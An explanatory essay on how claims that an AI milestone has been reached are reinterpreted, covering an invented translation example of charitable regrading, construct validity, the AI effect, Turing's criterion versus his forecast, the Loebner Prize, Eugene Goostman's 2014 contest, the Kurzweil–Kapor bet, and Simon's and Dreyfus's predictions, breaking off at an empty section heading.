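# How claims that an AI milestone has been reached are reinterpreted afterwards

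## What a milestone claim contains and how its verdict can change

A milestone claim is a statement that an AI system has reached a named level of ability. For example, someone might claim that a system has passed the Turing test, that it translates as well as a professional, or that it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as people across most mental tasks. People have argued over such claims from Alan Turing's 1950 paper to the September 2026 declarations that AGI had arrived. Often the two sides agree about what the system did but disagree about whether it passed, and both may be honest.

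*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the same 960 two-choice questions about pictures to people and to 20 AI models. People got 67% right when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81% when they read the question first and could look at the picture for as long as they liked. Thirteen models beat the first score, but only six beat the second. The seven models that beat only the first can be accurately reported as better or worse than humans on the same answers, depending on which human score is used.

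Kang and colleagues recommend the unhurried arrangement as the standard because it comes closest to how researchers test the models. That is a decent reason to prefer six over thirteen, but someone has to state it, because the word "human" alone does not determine which figure to use. Few papers give the details needed to decide. Of 101 papers introducing tests of this sort, 52 reported no *human baseline* (a measured human score to compare with a system's), and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

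### The parts of a claim

Take an invented prediction, written in 2010: "By 2020 a computer will translate news articles as well as a human." It sounds definite enough to bet on. Anyone who had to settle the bet would need to know seven things:

- the system: one program, or whichever program does best on the day
- the task: which languages, and what sort of article
- the human comparison: a professional translator, a student, anyone bilingual
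- the conditions: how much time, which tools, how many attempts
- the judge: who decides that two translations are equally good
- the date: "by 2020" could run out on the first day of that year or the last
- what success should show: that newspapers can use the product, or that a machine understands language

The sentence omits the conditions, the judge and the purpose, and it is vague about the rest. Forecasters would say it has almost no *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide whether a prediction came true.

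Claims about AGI have the same gaps. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets. The paper also covers questions about the judge that most discussions skip: who certifies the result, who may revise the standard later, and who benefits from a particular verdict. Aguilera Briones then tested one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The systems qualified as AGI under a definition based on task performance but not under three others. Under an economic definition, there was no verdict without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the tally illustrates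 the problem rather than measuring it.

### One result and seven changes

The following result for the translation prediction is also invented. In November 2020 a laboratory has its program, system A, translate 200 German news articles into English. Half are short agency reports and half long political pieces. Professional translators and language students translate the same articles. Bilingual readers score every translation out of 100 without knowing where it came from. The laboratory also publishes scores for a rival's program, for system A when an editor picks the best of ten drafts, and for a successor that it tested in October 2021.

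| | Short reports | Long political pieces | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Language students | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| System A | 90 | 78 | 84 |
| Rival system B | 76 | 90 | 83 |
| System A, best of ten drafts | 93 | 87 | 90 |
| Successor to A, October 2021 | 92 | 88 | 90 |

Whether the prediction came true depends on how it is read. By its *letter*, what the words literally say, system A passed by 84 to 82, because a student is a human. But newspapers don't hire students to translate their political coverage, and someone looking forward to machine translation in 2010 presumably had professionals in mind. By the prediction's *spirit*, what the author wanted the words to detect, system A therefore fell six points short. Judging by the letter avoids having to guess at the author's intentions ten years later, but it also allows comparisons the author would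 have rejected, such as one with a bilingual six-year-old.

Suppose the claim should be judged by its spirit, so the honest verdict is a miss. *Regrading* is judging an old prediction or test by a standard different from the one first stated. It is *charitable regrading* when it turns a miss or an unclear case into a success. Much of what is in the table could be used to do this.

The laboratory can compare system A with the students instead of the professionals. This is a *weaker comparison*, with humans who are fewer, less skilled or worse equipped than the claim suggests, and it turns a six-point loss into a two-point win. Or the laboratory can keep the professionals and report the best of ten drafts, which ties with them at 90. That result depends on *changed conditions*, because the professionals handed in one translation each, and an editor who can recognise the best of ten drafts contributes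 some of the skill. *Narrowed scope* takes even less effort, since system A ties with the professionals on short agency reports without any help. A headline about "news articles" can then leave out the system's poor results on long ones.

System A is good at the short pieces and system B at the long ones. If each system's better result is counted, "computers" match professionals at 90 on both, but the prediction was about "a computer", and no single computer in the table does so. Counting such *pooled systems* can be legitimate, since a newspaper could buy both programs and sort its articles between them, but then the claim is about that arrangement, and somebody should test it. *Late credit* relies on the successor, which reached 90 in October 2021. People say the prediction was right and only a year out. That may be fair as praise for the predictor's general foresight, but it is wrong as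 a verdict on the prediction, which specified a date.

A *widened conclusion* keeps the same numbers but claims more than the test measured. For example, someone might cite the 84 as evidence that machines now understand German, or that translation is no longer a viable career. The readers only marked English texts, which tested neither claim.

The seventh change goes the other way. A critic *raises the bar* when she declares a test insufficient only after a system has passed it. For example, she might write in 2010 that she will concede as soon as a program beats language students, and then, when one does, answer that news prose is formulaic and that poetry was always the real test.

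Developers can also combine these changes. If they report the best of ten drafts, use only short articles, and compare the program with students, it wins 93 to 82. They can then say in a press release that it is "far better than humans", even though it lost on the task as most people would have understood it.

### What the score is evidence of

Psychologists dealt with conclusions that go beyond a test's results long before AI researchers did. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a questionnaire whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the psychologist claims only that the questionnaire predicts sweating, the correlation is enough evidence. If she claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, she also needs evidence against rival explanations. For example, the questionnaire might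 measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat about exams. She could respond by showing that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness but not with career goals.

*Construct validity* is how far a test measures the ability it is named for. In the translation trial, the claim that bilingual readers gave system A 84 marks hardly depends on it. The claim that system A understands German depends on it a good deal, because a program might earn those marks by a method that fails on other articles.

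For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions researchers use to compare models. For each, they identified the phenomenon being measured, the task, the metric and the claim. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A reader can accept the score and still doubt that solving word problems demonstrates "reasoning". Among the benchmarks that defined their phenomenon, 47.8% used a definition that the reviewers classed as contested. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks included a comparison with a human baseline.

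*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) makes the harshest criticism, that many benchmarks are "largely useless" and misleading because they lack evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of validity, though in some cases this was only a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. The problem is probably worst for benchmarks that promise to measure *general* ability, which are also the ones people most like to cite when they announce a milestone. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticism, relays the argument of Raji and colleagues that such benchmarks misrepresent what any fixed set of questions can cover.

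### The AI effect

The *AI effect* is the tendency to keep raising the bar for intelligence by treating a task as a mark of it only until a machine succeeds at that task.

The best-known statement of the idea that an ability stops counting as intelligence once a machine has it is a misquotation. In *CV*, a page on his website, Larry Tesler dates his "theorem" to about 1970 and writes that people usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", when he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The popular version could be read as a joke about how a research field labels its work, but Tesler's version is about human pride. Many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal manages to do must not be intelligence.

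Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described the same pattern in her book *Machines Who Think*. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) quotes her recollection that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Krašovec adds that nobody says a task requires no real intelligence until a machine has done it.

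That "always" is too strong. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) recounts that Turing was at first content with chess as a test bed for machine intelligence, and that his opponents dismissed chess because it was bound by rules. This was in 1949, long before any computer played chess well, so they did not invent the objection to explain away a defeat. McCorduck's word "chorus" is also misleading, because the people who once called checkers a sign of thought and the people who later denied it may have been different people. When critics in a field hold different standards, they will look like a single critic who keeps changing his mind. Showing that someone raised their standard requires evidence of what it was before the result.

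The opposite error is the *ELIZA effect*, named after a simple chatbot of 1966, which is the tendency to see a mind in a program that has very little going on inside it. Gonçalves treats the two effects as mirror images and finds an early explanation of both in a 1948 report by Turing. Turing observed that we are little tempted to imagine intelligence in a thing whose behaviour we can explain and predict, so one person might consider an object intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, would not. On this account, knowing how a translation program works makes it seem less clever to the engineers who build it, so pride is not the only reason people discount AI.

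Not every change of mind about a milestone needs a special explanation. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people redefine "real intelligence" to keep humanity distinct, but it also says that our understanding of intelligence has grown. Both views can be true. A program that plays superb chess and can do nothing else shows that playing superbly doesn't require the general ability people had assumed it did.

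### Telling revision from regrading

Cronbach and Meehl give an example of a standard that changed for good reasons. People first judged temperature by touch, and at first they accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. They then found that observers agreed more about the mercury than about what they felt, and that melting points were nearly constant when measured with it. Eventually a theory of moving molecules explained why the mercury rose. By then, people could trust the thermometer when it disagreed with touch, even though touch had been the original standard. None of the evidence for the switch depended on whether anyone wanted a particular object to be hot.

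A machine's pass can similarly reveal that the test was poor. Suppose that after the translation trial a reader discovers that a translation loses only two points out of 100 for omitting a "not" and so reversing a minister's promise. Nobody demanded accuracy about negation in 2010, because nobody imagined that a fluent translation would get it wrong.

To distinguish this reader from the critic in the poetry example, it helps to ask whether the speaker stated the new requirement before the result, and whether they would have accepted the opposite result.

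The second question has some experimental support. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave people with strong views on the death penalty studies of whether it deters murder. According to Stafford (2017), in *How to overcome bias*, telling participants to be objective and unbiased made no difference, and both camps still found that the evidence favoured them. Other participants had to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Stafford says that this removed the bias completely. Lord and colleagues claim only that it corrected bias more than the instruction to be objective did, but they also found this effect in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Neither experiment dealt with machines, so applying the method to AI tests is an extrapolation, though a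 natural one.

The questions apply to both the critic and the laboratory. The critic never mentioned poetry before November 2020, and if system A had lost to the students, she would surely have cited the loss as proof that machines can't translate. If the students had won by 84 to 82, would the laboratory have announced that its system had failed to match humans, or would it have said that students were never the right comparison?

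Neither question decides a case alone. Some tests can fairly count against a program without a pass counting as proof of ability. A program that can't beat language students surely can't translate well, but one that beats them may still translate badly. A critic may use a test this way if she said beforehand that passing it would not be enough. The reader who found the missing "not" fails the first question, as does anyone who notices a flaw that nobody foresaw. The case for revision then depends on whether others can check the flaw and whether the new marking applies to everyone. The markers have to re-mark the professionals' translations along with system A's, and if the professionals turn out to drop more negations than the program does, the reader has to accept that result too.

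## Turing's wording and the contests held in its name, 1950–2014

Alan Turing wrote down both a criterion for machines to succeed at imitating people in conversation and a forecast of how well they would do by about 2000. A result can meet one without meeting the other. The most famous claim of a pass before the era of large language models, made in June 2014, relied on treating the forecast as the criterion.

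### The criterion and the forecast

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as with a man and a woman. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss.

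Turing's criterion contains no percentage and no time limit. To apply it, someone would have to run the man–woman game first, count the interrogators' mistakes, and then see whether a machine causes as many. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, complains that readers dismiss the man–woman game as a distraction when it is part of the scoring. He also points out that Turing was offering a criterion, not a definition. Turing accepted that interrogators might identify a thinking machine because it thought very differently from a person. Passing would therefore be evidence of thinking, but failing would be only weak evidence against it.

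Several pages later, Turing wrote that he believed computers with roughly a billion bits of storage would, in about fifty years, play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling the two players apart after five minutes of questions. He added that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

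A machine that holds interrogators to 70% correct identifications fulfils Turing's forecast, but it is still caught more often than the 50% expected from blind guessing. To meet his criterion, it must mislead interrogators as often as men do. Suppose men mislead the interrogator in 45% of games. A machine that does so in 33% fulfils the forecast but not the criterion. If men succeed in only 20%, a machine that succeeds in 22% meets the criterion but not the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the five-minute limit as adjustable settings that Turing fixed only in his prediction, and *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

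Turing himself added some confusion by describing the test differently in a 1952 radio discussion. There, he said a machine has to fool a considerable part of a jury of non-experts. He left out the comparison with the man–woman game and did not specify what proportion of the jury the machine had to fool.

### How the forecast became a pass mark

Under the *30% rule*, a program passes the Turing test if it fools more than 30% of its judges in five-minute conversations. The number comes from Turing's forecast that an interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right, and so at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah (2015) quote the forecast and then restate it, "to put this more simply", as the condition for passing.

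The rule that a machine passes by fooling 30 percent of judges comes from subtracting Turing's 70 percent from 100. The subtraction is correct, but the rule treats his estimate of how far engineers would have got by a certain date as a pass mark. Turing also wrote about an average interrogator's chance of being right, whereas a contest counts how many of one day's judges were right.

By this rule, machines had passed long before 2014. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions PC Therapist, a program that fooled half of its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot, which did even better at a demonstration in 2011. Neither trial was large or careful enough to support much of a conclusion about an average interrogator.

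### The Loebner Prize

PC Therapist's success came at the first Loebner Prize contest. Hugh Loebner had launched the prize in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, and the contest ran almost every year until 2019. Usually, a judge exchanged typed messages with a program and a hidden person, then tried to tell which was which.

Each year, the program that judges found most human-like won the prize's bronze award and a few thousand dollars. The silver award of $25,000 was for the first program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation, and forecasters later wrote it into a question about general AI. The gold award of $100,000 also required the program to handle images and sound. The contest was to end once a program won gold, but no program ever won silver or gold.

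A "winner of the Loebner Prize" was the best of that year's entries, however weak the field was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that fairly unsubtle questions exposed all the programs of the 1990s, and that their programmers were aiming for the annual award and did not expect to pass Turing's test. No program had therefore come close to Turing's forecast by the date he gave. Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of the test in his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008). Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, disliked the contest so much that he offered a prize to anyone who could stop it, and Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor.

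The organisers also kept changing the conditions, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. Until 1995 each conversation kept to a single topic. PC Therapist's topic was "whimsical conversation", in which a nonsensical reply does little to show that the speaker is a program. Judges had five minutes with each contestant in 2003, more than 20 minutes with each pair from 2004 to 2007, five minutes with a pair in 2008 and 2009, and 25 from 2010. In 2008, one of the five-minute years, a program named Elbot fooled three of 12 judges, and a fourth would have put it over 30%. The chatbot Mitsuku won for the fifth time at the last contest, but that contest was not a Turing test, because it had no hidden humans and visitors knew they were chatting with programs.

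### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko were the main developers of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot dating from 2001. Its character is a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who writes in imperfect English and owns a guinea pig. Veselov explained the choice of character by saying that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything".

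On 6 and 7 June 2014, around the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran a contest at the Royal Society in London with Goostman and four other programs. Each of the 30 judges played five games, one against each program. In each game, the judge had five minutes to question a program and a person side by side on a split screen. This was often only enough time to send each four or five messages. The judge then marked each as human, machine or unsure.

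Goostman scored 33%, Elbot 27%, JFred 20%, Ultra Hal 13% and Cleverbot 7%. Three years earlier, Cleverbot had fooled more than half of an audience elsewhere, which suggests that these figures depend heavily on the setting.

The next day the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program had passed the test "for the very first time", and that Goostman had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. Much of the press repeated this. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014) asked in its headline whether the program really thinks, but accepted that it had passed.

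The statement about the 33% was wrong. Warwick and Shah's notes on the ten successful games show that six judges marked Goostman as human and four marked it as unsure. They counted both, reasoning that an unsure judge has not made the right identification. They considered and rejected a looser count that would have included mistakes about the person. Their notes also allow two stricter counts.

| What counts as fooling a judge | Judges out of 30 | Share |
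|---|---|---|
| A mistake or "unsure" about either the program or the person | 13 | 43% |
| Any mark except "machine" for Goostman (the organisers' count) | 10 | 33% |
| "Human" for Goostman | 6 | 20% |
| "Human" for Goostman and "machine" for the person | 2 | 7% |

In Turing's game the interrogator has to say which witness is the machine and which is the person, so a wrong answer misidentifies both. Only two of the 30 judges, or 7%, made that mistake with Goostman. That figure is unfair to Goostman, though, because the other judges did not have to choose. Seven gave the program and the person the same mark, even though the organisers had told them that one was a machine. Another marked the person as a machine and was unsure about Goostman. If that judge had chosen wrongly and the seven had split evenly, six or seven judges would have been wrong, a little over 20%. Goostman may therefore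 have fallen short in 2014 of the 30% that Turing had forecast for about 2000.

The sample was also small. If we accept the organisers' count of ten out of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 51%. Ten was the lowest number that could pass, because passing required more than 30% and nine out of 30 is exactly 30%.

### What the organisers kept and what they changed

Warwick and Shah kept much of Turing's set-up: typed messages, a hidden person alongside the machine, free choice of topic, a broad mix of judges, and a five-minute limit. Many rival contests had dropped at least one of these.

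The organizers of the Royal Society test left out the man–woman game, without which nobody could apply Turing's criterion, and added an "unsure" option. They also changed the role of the human witness. Turing wanted the witness to help the interrogator, but the hidden humans at the Royal Society were told only to be themselves and not to reveal who they were. When a judge asked one of them, a teenager, whether he was a computer, the teenager answered, "What do you think?" Five of the 30 judges who met Goostman mistook the human for the machine, which would be surprising if the humans had been trying hard to prevent it.

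Warwick also widened the conclusion before the event. In the University of Reading's *Computer or human* (2 June 2014), he said that a machine that can fool you into believing it is human is "considered to be a living, thinking being". The 2015 paper is more careful and lets readers decide whether Goostman thinks. A later post about the organisers' book on Cambridge University Press's blog seems to go further, denying that Goostman passed "in the sense that Turing would have envisaged".

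The organisers handled the threshold better than their critics acknowledged. The University of Reading published the 30% rule four days before the contest began. It had also described 29%, the best result from a similar event in 2012, as falling short, so it had already accepted a verdict it presumably didn't want. However, the announced rule was that a program would pass if judges *mistook it for a human* more than 30% of the time, and by that wording Goostman failed with a score of 20%.

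Shah had rejected the 30% rule before the event. She thought it was based on a misreading of one of Turing's predictions, noted that a program had already met it in 1991, and wanted at least 70% of judges to find a machine's conversation human-like. The paper she wrote with Warwick a year later still uses the 30% rule.

### Did the critics raise the bar?

Critics denounced the result quickly and nearly unanimously. WNYC's *The Turing Test Is Not What You Think It Is* (2014) called the denunciations "a bit odd" and compared the result to a football match that the weaker team wins on penalties. The comparison is fair if the critics had accepted the contest's rules beforehand and objected only after they saw the result.

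In 2014, critics of the claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test disputed its 30% threshold by citing Turing's 1950 paper, not by setting a new standard. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, quoted in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, said that Turing never set 30% as a pass mark, and cited the 1950 criterion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same point in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"*, and added that Turing's sample dialogue shows the level of conversation he had in mind. In that dialogue, a machine explains why nobody would want a sonnet to compare them to a winter's day.

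Aaronson also tried the chatbot, or at least the version that was online. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it replied that it couldn't make a choice right now and asked where he was from. It put the number of legs on a camel at "something between 2 and 4". Several of the judges at the Royal Society had talked about the weather instead of asking questions like these, which helps explain why they were fooled, although Turing's paper does not require an average interrogator to ask good questions. Veselov himself said that the conditions of the contest had made the task simpler and that there was "no scientific breakthrough".

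The objection to the persona is harder to judge. In Knibbs's *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*, the security researcher Joseph Bonneau called the Ukrainian teenager "a big loophole" and said that a pass requires simulating a literate adult with no language barrier. Warwick and Shah reply that any machine imitating a person needs some character, and that Goostman mostly didn't reveal its own. It stated its age in only one of the ten successful games. But four of the six judges who marked it as human also identified it as a non-native speaker of English, so the persona helped excuse odd sentences even when the boy's age never came up. Bonneau's objection fits the spirit of the test, but Turing wrote no rule against such a character and expected the machine to pretend, so critics who wanted to exclude child personas should have said so before 2014.

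### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Two people had written detailed rules for a Turing test before 2014. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the test by 2029. The loser gives $20,000 to a charity of the winner's choice, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet. The two men took months to agree on the terms. *A Wager on the Turing Test* sets them out and defines a human as a biological person with no machine or genetic enhancement beyond the level of 2001.

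According to *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), a test proceeds as follows:

1. A committee of three takes charge. Kurzweil or his nominee has one seat, Kapor or his nominee has another, and the two of them choose somebody with a middle position for the third. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human foils, the people with whom the computer competes. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.
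3. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text message for two hours apiece. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 in total.
4. Each judge then declares each of the four to be human or machine. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
5. Each judge also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank has to equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the foils.

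The computer must pass both the vote and the ranking. A computer that persuades two judges it is human still fails if every judge ranks it last, but it doesn't have to come first. Suppose the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 1, one foil 4, 4 and 4, and the other two foils 3, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3. The computer's median is 2, which equals the medians of two foils, so it passes the ranking. The ranking is closer to Turing's criterion than the 30% rule is, because it compares the machine's performance with that of people under the same conditions.

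Kurzweil and Kapor also limited later changes to the rules. The two men can amend the rules by agreement, or the committee can if either is unavailable, but only if a rule proves inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out, or contrary to Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine. The condition about intent leaves some room for argument, because people have disagreed about Turing's intent since 1950.

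A session consists of at least three trials, each with its own interviews and votes, but the rules don't state how many the computer has to win. This is a larger gap, because with only three judges per trial, luck matters a lot. A program that each judge independently took for a human one time in three, roughly Goostman's rate by the organisers' count, would win the vote in about 26% of trials. It would get through the voting 59% of the time if one win out of three were enough, but less than 2% of the time if it had to win all three. The ranking would lower both figures, but the committee would still do well to settle the number of wins required before anyone calls a session.

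Goostman fell far short of the bet's terms. It played five-minute games, while the bet required two-hour interviews, and it fooled at most a third of its judges, when it needed to fool two thirds. Nobody had ranked it against the humans, and no committee had met. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, Kapor answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

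Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, also called the announcement about Goostman premature, even though people around the world were congratulating him on winning his bet with Kapor. He objected that five minutes is too short and that the persona of a child with limited English effectively restricts the conversation. The 2002 rules of the bet support his objection to the time limit but not to the persona, because they let every candidate give a fictional history. Kurzweil had noticed a weakness in his and Kapor's rules, though a persona that excuses a few odd sentences is unlikely to convince judges through two hours of questions. He also reported that Goostman repeated itself word for word and lost track of what he had told it.

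Kurzweil had expected something like this in *The Singularity Is Near*, his book about accelerating technology. He wrote that machines able to pass the test would not arrive on a single day, because definitions of the test vary from person to person. "Knowledgeable observers, probably including myself" would debunk the early claims, and the real threshold would have been crossed long before most people agreed that a machine had passed. This is a plausible account of how opinion changes, but it doesn't provide a way to identify which of the rejected claims was the first correct one. Kurzweil and Kapor have their written procedure for that.

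The bet still appears to be open in December 2026. Newer systems have done far better than Goostman in other experiments, and Wellyanto and colleagues cite one in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games. Such results can't decide the bet because a computer has to pass in a session held under the 2002 rules. Kurzweil, any committee member or the foundation can call a session at any time, but anyone other than the foundation has to find the money for a session held before the final one in 2029. If no computer has passed by the end of that year, Kapor wins.

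## Forecasters judging their own predictions, 1957–2020

Kurzweil and Kapor left the verdict on their bet to a committee. Most people who make predictions about AI don't appoint judges, and years later they often judge their own predictions. They know best what they meant, but they also have the most to gain from a favorable verdict.

### Simon's four predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. Simon, a political scientist and economist, had helped to write one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in logic. He and his colleague Allen Newell had prepared the talk together, and they published it two months later as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They made four predictions for the next ten years:

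1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

The ten-year deadline for a computer to become chess champion passed in November 1967, and no computer was close. MIT's program Mac Hack began entering human tournaments that year. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a memo defending AI research, rated its play no higher than "creditably good tournament chess".

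The theorem prediction failed too, unless one reads it generously. The best candidate is probably a lemma in lattice theory that the program SAM V proved in about 1966, which Guard and colleagues described in *Semi-Automated Mathematics* (1969). The lemma was new, but mathematicians were steering the program, and few people would call the result important. A more popular story was that a computer had found a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Papert traced it to a summer meeting in 1956, where people worked through some proposed rules by hand and got an elegant proof that Pappus had already found in about 300 AD.

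By 1967, programs had become a respectable kind of psychological theory, but most theories were not programs. This prediction and two others failed. The fourth, about music, is harder to grade because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics had to approve, or how many.

In *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), an interview by Doug Stewart for the magazine Omni, Simon judged three of his predictions right and one wrong. He listed them from memory, and some of his wording was easier to satisfy than the original. The computer had to prove "a significant mathematical theorem", with no mention of the theorem being new, and the music had to be "of aesthetic interest". Simon said he had played recordings of two computer compositions from the University of Illinois to several professional musicians, without identifying the music, and that they found it aesthetically interesting.

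Hiding the composer was a sensible precaution, but Simon chose the judges himself, and "interesting" is weaker praise than "considerable aesthetic value". The original talk had also already reported that a competent judge found the Illinois computer's music "aesthetically interesting", according to the long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). If that verdict was enough to fulfil the prediction, it had come true before Simon made it.

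On psychology, Simon allowed that "we could quibble about the word *most*". But that word was what made his claim a prediction, because he already regarded his own programs as psychological theories in 1957. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call that view a bold claim for almost anyone else.

Simon did admit that he had missed on chess, though only "by a factor of four", because he now thought it would take 40 years instead of ten. His "alibi" was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. In May 1997, three years after the interview, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Simon's 1994 forecast was therefore almost exactly right, but his 1957 forecast was still wrong by 30 years, and "a factor of four" makes that error sound small.

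After Deep Blue's win, Simon was even less apologetic. When William Rapaport, a computer scientist writing about the Turing test, emailed to ask where the chess prediction had appeared, Simon replied that all four predictions had been "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He added that he would make them again for the same reasons, and wrote in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn" (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

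Those reasons are a better defence of him than the dates are. Simon and Newell expected machines to succeed through *heuristics*, rules of thumb for choosing a few promising options, because no computer could examine every line of play. Fernand Gobet's obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* says that Simon felt vindicated by Deep Blue but was disappointed that it won essentially by brute force. In public, Simon gave more of the credit to the machine's chess knowledge. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and Toshinori Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue had only doubled its speed since losing to Kasparov in 1996, which let it look ahead just a fraction of a move further. They concluded that most of the improvement had to come from better chess knowledge. They may well have been right about that year's improvement, but Deep Blue's strength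 still depended heavily on its ability to examine 200 million positions a second.

### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

One reader of the 1958 paper mocked its optimism in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958) and advised would-be forecasters, "Never make negative predictions." The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was ridiculed for decades for a negative prediction that he denied making.

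In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) argued that AI researchers had some easy early successes and then stalled. His evidence included a chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw, which had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Simon told Omni that the child was "a pretty bright one". Dreyfus also wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess".

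In 1967 Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. The newsletter SIGART printed the moves with no comment except Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. If so, the game didn't refute him, but it did show that the statement was no longer true, since he called himself a "rank amateur", according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017).

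Others turned Dreyfus's anecdote about the child into a forecast. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) quotes a 1997 news report that Dreyfus had "bluntly asserted" that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Martin and Williams found no such assertion in the RAND report, only the result of one game. The story still circulates. A post on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, says Dreyfus believed that a computer couldn't beat even a child.

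The day after Kasparov's defeat, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said on television that it was time for sceptics "to start moving the goal posts", and named Dreyfus as someone who had once been sure that no machine could play chess. Dreyfus answered that he had said "from the beginning" that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. Martin and Williams checked this claim too, and the report partly supports him. It says that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and chess is such a problem, but a table in the same report lists chess among "uncomputable games".

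Another sentence in Dreyfus's report is fairer to hold against him. As Papert quotes it, "significant developments" in two areas of intelligent activity, one of which included chess, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". Mac Hack and Deep Blue both ran on digital computers, the sort that Dreyfus considered inadequate. Whether he was wrong therefore depends on the word "significant", and he gave no test for what counted as significant. Papert saw in 1968 that Dreyfus could either deny that Mac Hack was significant, which would set the standard well above the play of ordinary people, or accept that it was, which would mean his theory was wrong about the limits of digital computers. By 1997 only the second position was at all plausible.

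### How experts explain their misses

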